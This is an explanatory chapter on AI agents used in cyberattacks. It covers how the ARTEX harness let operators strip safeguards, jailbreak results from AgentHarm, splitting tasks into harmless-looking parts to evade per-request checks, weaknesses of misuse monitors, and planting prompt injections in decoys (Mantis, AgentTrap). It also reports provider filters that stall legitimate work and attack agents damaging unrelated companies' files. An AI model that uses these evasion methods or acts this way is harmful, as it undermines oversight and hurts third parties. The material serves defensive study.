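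ABC News's phrase "Nothing new, just faster" describes the techniques fairly but understates the effect on victims. An intrusion that takes three hours can be over before anyone reads the first alert. Low costs also change who is worth attacking. Small organisations have often been safe partly because they were not worth a person's time. No skilled intruder would spend a week on each of 292 targets with little chance of finding money, but an operator can send agents to all of them for a few dollars.

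The overwritten app files are harder to reconcile with this view. Attackers have long used exposed keys and tampered with other companies' software. But the operator had asked for cryptocurrency, and the agents' search led them into an unrelated company, whose users could then have been harmed. Agents may therefore harm people who have no connection to anything the operator intended.

The lack of new techniques may also be temporary, because they come from the model and ARTEX lets the operator change models. Most operators in Check Point's study chose cheap Chinese models, most often from the DeepSeek Flash family. Safeguards interrupted only one operator, who was using Claude Opus 5.5 and then switched to Chinese models. Leading systems have already found unknown flaws in *AgentCyberRange*, so the same copy of ARTEX could become capable of new attacks once a stronger model is cheap enough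 and doesn't refuse the work.

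## What can stop an operator who means harm

ARTEX's operators could change its code, its instructions and its model, because the program ran on machines they controlled. Anyone who runs their own harness can likewise delete a spending limit, switch off approvals or rewrite the rules in the profile. Making these safeguards harder to remove would not help much, because the operator can write a new working harness in about a hundred lines of code. A control meant to bind the operator therefore has to be in something they do not own, such as the model, the service that runs it or the system under attack.

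A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let $q$ be the chance that a layer of defence stops an attack. If the layers worked independently, the chance of an attack getting past all of them would be

$$(1-q_{\text{harness}})(1-q_{\text{model}})(1-q_{\text{provider}})(1-q_{\text{target}})$$

An operator who owns the harness can set the first $q$ to 0. Suppose the model refuses 90% of attacks, the provider stops half of the rest, and the target's own defences stop 80% of what remains. Then $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.2$, or 1%, of attacks succeed. If the operator instead downloads a model and removes its safety training, the values of $q$ for the model and provider also fall to 0, and 20% succeed. These numbers are invented, and real layers are not independent, since an attacker whose request is refused can switch models, as one ARTEX user did.

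### Hosted agents and default settings

The argument from ownership does not apply to hosted agents. The provider runs the harness on its own servers and the customer only types requests, so safeguards in the profile or the action module do bind the customer. Anthropic measured a small example of this in September 2026, using requests that could encourage disordered eating. Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers 95.69% of the time through the API, the connection for outside software, with no standing instructions, and 99.43% of the time on Anthropic's own site, which adds the company's instructions. A developer who uses the API can leave those instructions out.

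The provider keeps some control even when the customer has written the whole harness, because the model still runs on the provider's servers. According to Notebookcheck, if OpenAI's checks flag an action by GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT or Codex, the user has to review it before the agent continues, but through the API the task stops. A review does little against a malicious user if that user's own approval is enough to continue, so stopping the task is the stronger control.

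Default settings also matter for people who misuse an agent on impulse or have little technical skill. ChaosGPT's user turned off approvals, but these people may never look for that setting. But somebody else can remove the safeguards once and share the result. People who installed ARTEX got a harness whose defaults already suited an attack.

### Refusing harmful tasks

Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and customers of a commercial service cannot edit the weights that hold this training. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the training still worked when a model was running as an agent. It used 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each task had four versions, with more or less detail and with or without a hint about which tool to use first, for a total of 440. In one task, the agent has to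 find someone who forges passports and email them an order. The tools were imitations that returned prepared text.

Ordinary code did most of the scoring. It checked, for example, whether the email had gone to the right address, and gave partial credit. The score therefore distinguishes a model that agrees to a task but does it badly from one that carries it out. Every task also had a harmless counterpart, to measure what the model could do when it had no reason to refuse.

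| Model, 2024 | Harm score | Refused | Harm score with a jailbreak | Refused with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.5% | 56.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |

The jailbreak was a fixed text researchers wrote for chatbots, and it needed only slight changes to work on agents. It did not make the models less competent. The jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse and 82% on the harmless tasks.

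Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried adding a plain instruction to refuse harmful requests. GPT-4o then refused 82.6% of tasks without the jailbreak and 89.4% with it, which is some evidence that a cautious default profile helps against casual misuse. The instruction worked less well on other models, and Mistral Large 2 still refused no tasks with the jailbreak. The owner of a harness can also delete the instruction.

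Newer models refuse more reliably, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1, running in Claude Code without the extra filters of its public service, 61 malicious requests ten times each. The model refused 90.3% of them and completed 98.4% of a matching set of harmless and dual-use requests. Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6% of the malicious requests and completed 99.7% of the others. A model's refusal rate on one kind of task is evidently a poor guide to its rate on another. On 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer, Opus 5 refused 93.75% and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%.

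OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks. OpenAI has also trained the new model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Its answers therefore depend partly on what the provider knows about the account, and the operator cannot change that by editing the agent's harness.

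### Tasks split into harmless-looking parts

AgentHarm's tasks are openly malicious, but a careful operator can hide the goal. The espionage group that used Claude Code in 2025 gave each sub-agent a small job that looked legitimate on its own. A service that judges requests one at a time cannot recognise such a job as part of an attack. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude that an effective defence needs further evidence, such as a reliable way to link requests from the same person.

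A monitor is usually a second model that reads the agent's run and can stop it. It has more evidence to judge when the whole task is in one conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 kinds of monitor on runs that included 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to thirteen requests. At message 14 of one run, the agent drafts a fake email to collect passwords, and at message 25 it commits to sending it. It gathers the passwords that come back, logs in, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor would have no grounds to raise an alarm at message 1, but by message 71 it would be too late to stop the theft.

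The researchers therefore defined a harm window. It opens at $E$, when the agent first commits to anything harmful, and closes at $O_{\text{exec}}$, when it carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first alarm $t^*$ satisfies

$$E \le t^* \le O_{\text{exec}}$$

Given one harmful run and one harmless run, the monitors that judged the agent's actions scored the harmful one as more suspicious about 95% of the time. However, all 17 monitors were poor at raising the first alarm within the required window. A monitor like this could help a provider decide which accounts to ban after an attack, but it would be less reliable at preventing one. A model wrote the agent's messages and the tool results in the split tasks, so real attackers may behave differently.

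False alarms are a further problem for a large service. Pramod and colleagues allowed their monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless runs. Suppose that one run in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor catches 90% of those. The share of its alarms that are correct would be

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.9}{0.0001 \times 0.9 + 0.9999 \times 0.1} \approx 0.0009,$$

or about one in 1,100. No provider could have people read all of them, so it needs a much lower rate of false alarms or several stages of checking.

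### What a provider can check

Anthropic checks Fable 5.1's traffic in two stages. A small detector reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes on anything that seems related to cybersecurity. A separate model, trained for the purpose, then helps decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic weighted its training examples towards long agent tasks because these make large-scale abuse possible. On most of its products, Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. Anthropic therefore concludes that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help than that older model.

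For dual-use work, the filter lets anyone search source code for flaws but blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually ship software. The reasoning is that defenders generally have the source code for their own software, while attackers often do not. Anthropic accepts that this stops some honest researchers.

A provider can also restrict who gets a model. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card, published on April 7, 2026, described a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers had anything as capable.

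*Behold Mythos!* reports that the next generation came in two versions: Claude Mythos 5, which went first to Glasswing partners, and Claude Fable 5, a public version with filters that refuse flagged requests or pass them to a weaker model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help it deal with malicious activity. By September, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had identical weights and differed only in their safeguards. Customers needed Anthropic's approval to get the looser safeguards and could not get around this by rewriting their own harness.

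OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced capabilities at first. OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, part of its security product range. The standard version of the model refuses to write even a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that demonstrates a flaw is real.

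These restrictions also affect people who mean no harm. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned its safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Hugging Face's investigators had already encountered this problem in July. Vetting can reduce the problem for users who pass it, but a hospital with one IT employee is less likely to be selected as a partner than a large bank.

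Provider controls also don't help when the provider leaves them off. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public service would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which implies that its own models were running without them. It has since introduced stricter isolation, and it monitors complete runs inside the company.

### Getting a model without the provider's consent

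A banned attacker can open another account. In May 2026 Google described attackers who automated the sign-up process, including the checks meant to keep programs out, and used trial offers to avoid paying. Others used services that pool many people's accounts behind one connection. Pooling makes a ban less disruptive to the attacker and mixes the attacker's requests with other traffic, which makes it harder for the provider to link them. Google recommends that providers look for the network traces these services leave.

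Some attackers use a stranger's model instead. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, describes an agent that the security company Symantec discovered using a decoy AI service that appeared unprotected. The agent searched the internet for exposed models and used them to plan its attacks. Its instructions covered about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval, such as stealing passwords and installing programs that generate cryptocurrency. The decoy never ran those tools, so the instructions show what the designers intended but not how well the agent worked.

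An attacker who hijacks a model makes the victim pay for its use and avoids account bans. If the attacker has stolen a key to a commercial service, the provider sees a paying customer's account and may suspend the victim. If the exposed model runs on the victim's own computer, there may be no provider monitoring it. Identity checks cannot solve this, so owners have to secure their keys and servers.

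Attackers who download an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can copy, don't have to steal a model and can use it without supervision. They can also modify it to remove the safety training. In *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, Fabian (2026) expected in August 2026 that open-weight models would match the leading models' current cyber capabilities within six to twelve months. Fabian heads the red teams at Google, which sells closed models, but AISI had found a similar lag in its own tests.

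If he is right, then some time between February and August 2027 anyone will be able to run a model that hacks as well as the best models of August 2026. Staged access then only gives defenders a head start. Its value depends on how many flaws they find and fix in those months, and whether their customers install the fixes.

### Publishing attack tools

Researchers who build a harness for hacking have to decide whether to publish it. In 2024, when Pasquini and colleagues looked for attack agents to test their decoys against, they found only three that were publicly available. The makers of two others said they could not share their code at the time. Pasquini and colleagues suspected that some researchers feared misuse and that companies wanted to avoid liability. This shortage is an argument for publishing, since other people cannot easily check a defence without agents to attack it.

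Testers also want to know what they will face. Fabian argues that a red team can best prepare its organisation by building its own attack agent. He suggests automating one part of an ordinary exercise at a time, such as reconnaissance, and connecting the parts later. His argument supports building such agents, but not necessarily releasing them. Google can keep its own agents private, but a tester in a small firm may depend on free software.

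The case against publishing the code is that attackers download it too, as they did with Hexstrike, Strix and ARTEX. ARTEX's developer may well have intended it only for learning and authorised tests, but that does not reduce the harm attackers do with it.

Withdrawing a tool after release seems to achieve little. ARTEX's developer removed its code, but enough copies remained for it to keep spreading. The decision that matters therefore comes before publication, when a developer could, for example, share the code only with vetted testers, as providers do with their strongest models.

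Withholding a harness also delays attackers less than it once did, because newer models can use standard tools to carry out some attacks that required special software with older models. The case for secrecy is now stronger for parts that a model cannot easily recreate, such as a working exploit for a flaw that nobody has fixed.

### Defences at the target

The owner of a system can protect it without knowing which model or harness an attacker uses. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. The ARTEX cases make this plausible, since the agents mostly exploited weaknesses that defenders already know how to fix.

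Fabian notes that most organisations struggle with weak passwords, passwords left in files, and accounts with too much access, and that agents are very good at finding these weaknesses quickly. A company that follows the usual security advice but waits for a person to approve every response could still lose its data overnight. Some responses, such as cutting off an account that suddenly starts copying thousands of files, would have to be automatic.

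Owners also have less time to install fixes. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards off, a set of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser. The model produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Mozilla had already fixed these flaws in the next version, and the test left out the browser's sandbox and some other protections. Even so, an organisation that takes three months to update its software is at greater risk if an attacker can turn a known flaw into an exploit almost every time.

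Defenders can use agents to find software flaws before attackers do. Google's agent Big Sleep searches for unknown flaws and has found at least one in real software. Google says that Big Sleep also helped find another that attackers were about to use, and that the company blocked them before they could. A second agent, CodeMender, writes fixes, though Google still described it as experimental in May 2026. Google chose which successes to report, so these examples do not show how often the agents miss a flaw or write a bad fix.

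A public contest gives a better idea of the success rate. In August 2025, DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. The finalists' systems had to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software. Together they found 54 of these flaws and patched 43 of them, and found another 18 that nobody had planted. The models behind these systems are now more than a year old.

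Finding a flaw can also be easier than exploiting it. In another of Anthropic's tests, on about 830 starting points in open-source programs, Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials but took full control of the program on only 17 targets. This difference favours the defender, who can often repair the code after seeing the crash, while an attacker has to complete the exploit. But an attacker may need only one serious flaw, so the defender has to deal with all of them.

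### Turning prompt injection against the attacker

Prompt injection is usually a danger to the operator of an agent, which makes it useful when that operator is an intruder. Pasquini and colleagues built a system called Mantis on this idea. It works in four steps:

1. Mantis runs fake services beside the real ones, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins.
2. The attacking agent finds a fake service and breaks into it. Mantis waits for this, so ordinary visitors do not receive the planted text.
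3. Mantis adds instructions to the fake service's reply, in a form that a person looking at the screen would not see.
4. The agent reads the reply and follows the instructions. In the active version, it runs a program that gives the defender control of the attacker's computer. In the passive version, it starts exploring an endless set of fake folders.

Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis against the three available agents, running mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each agent attacked three practice computers, ten times for each combination of settings. The agents usually succeeded in nine or ten of ten attempts without Mantis, but less than 3% of the time with it. Mantis achieved its own aim in about 95% of runs. The researchers had chosen very easy targets, which made the test harder for Mantis because an agent could get into the real service within a few steps. Most of Mantis's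 failures occurred when an agent could not break into the fake service and moved on to the real one.

Taking over an attacker's computer raises legal and ethical problems, and achieves little if the attacker runs the agent in a sandbox. Trapping the agent in endless folders avoids both problems. In the tests, agents that had started exploring rarely left, and adding more folders made each step more expensive because the model had to read longer lists. An agent that summarised what it read cost its operator less. A simple limit on spending or steps would end the search, so an intruder has good reason to keep some of the safeguards in the harness.

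Mantis's results are from 2024, and its method depends on attack agents being vulnerable to prompt injection. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist such injection, which protects a criminal's attack agent as well as an ordinary user's email assistant. Xu and colleagues describe the wider pattern as an arms race, in which work on securing agents and work on using them for attack and defence keep driving each other forward.

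Attackers can also prepare their agents for decoys. One attack agent discussed in *Say Shibboleth* identified common types of decoy in 97% of cases when its instructions described what to look for, and in 19% without that description. Defenders can make decoys less predictable, but that takes more work than installing standard ones.

*AgentTrap* (2026) describes a decoy that changes its replies as the attack develops. In tests with eight agents on a web application with one real flaw and one fake one, the share of attacks that succeeded against the real flaw fell from 95.8% to 79.2%. This was a much smaller effect than Mantis had, although the agents and targets were different. The decoy also got the agents to reveal their operators' access keys in 18.8% of runs. If a key belongs to a commercial model service, the defender can report it to the provider, which can close the account the attack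 is running on.
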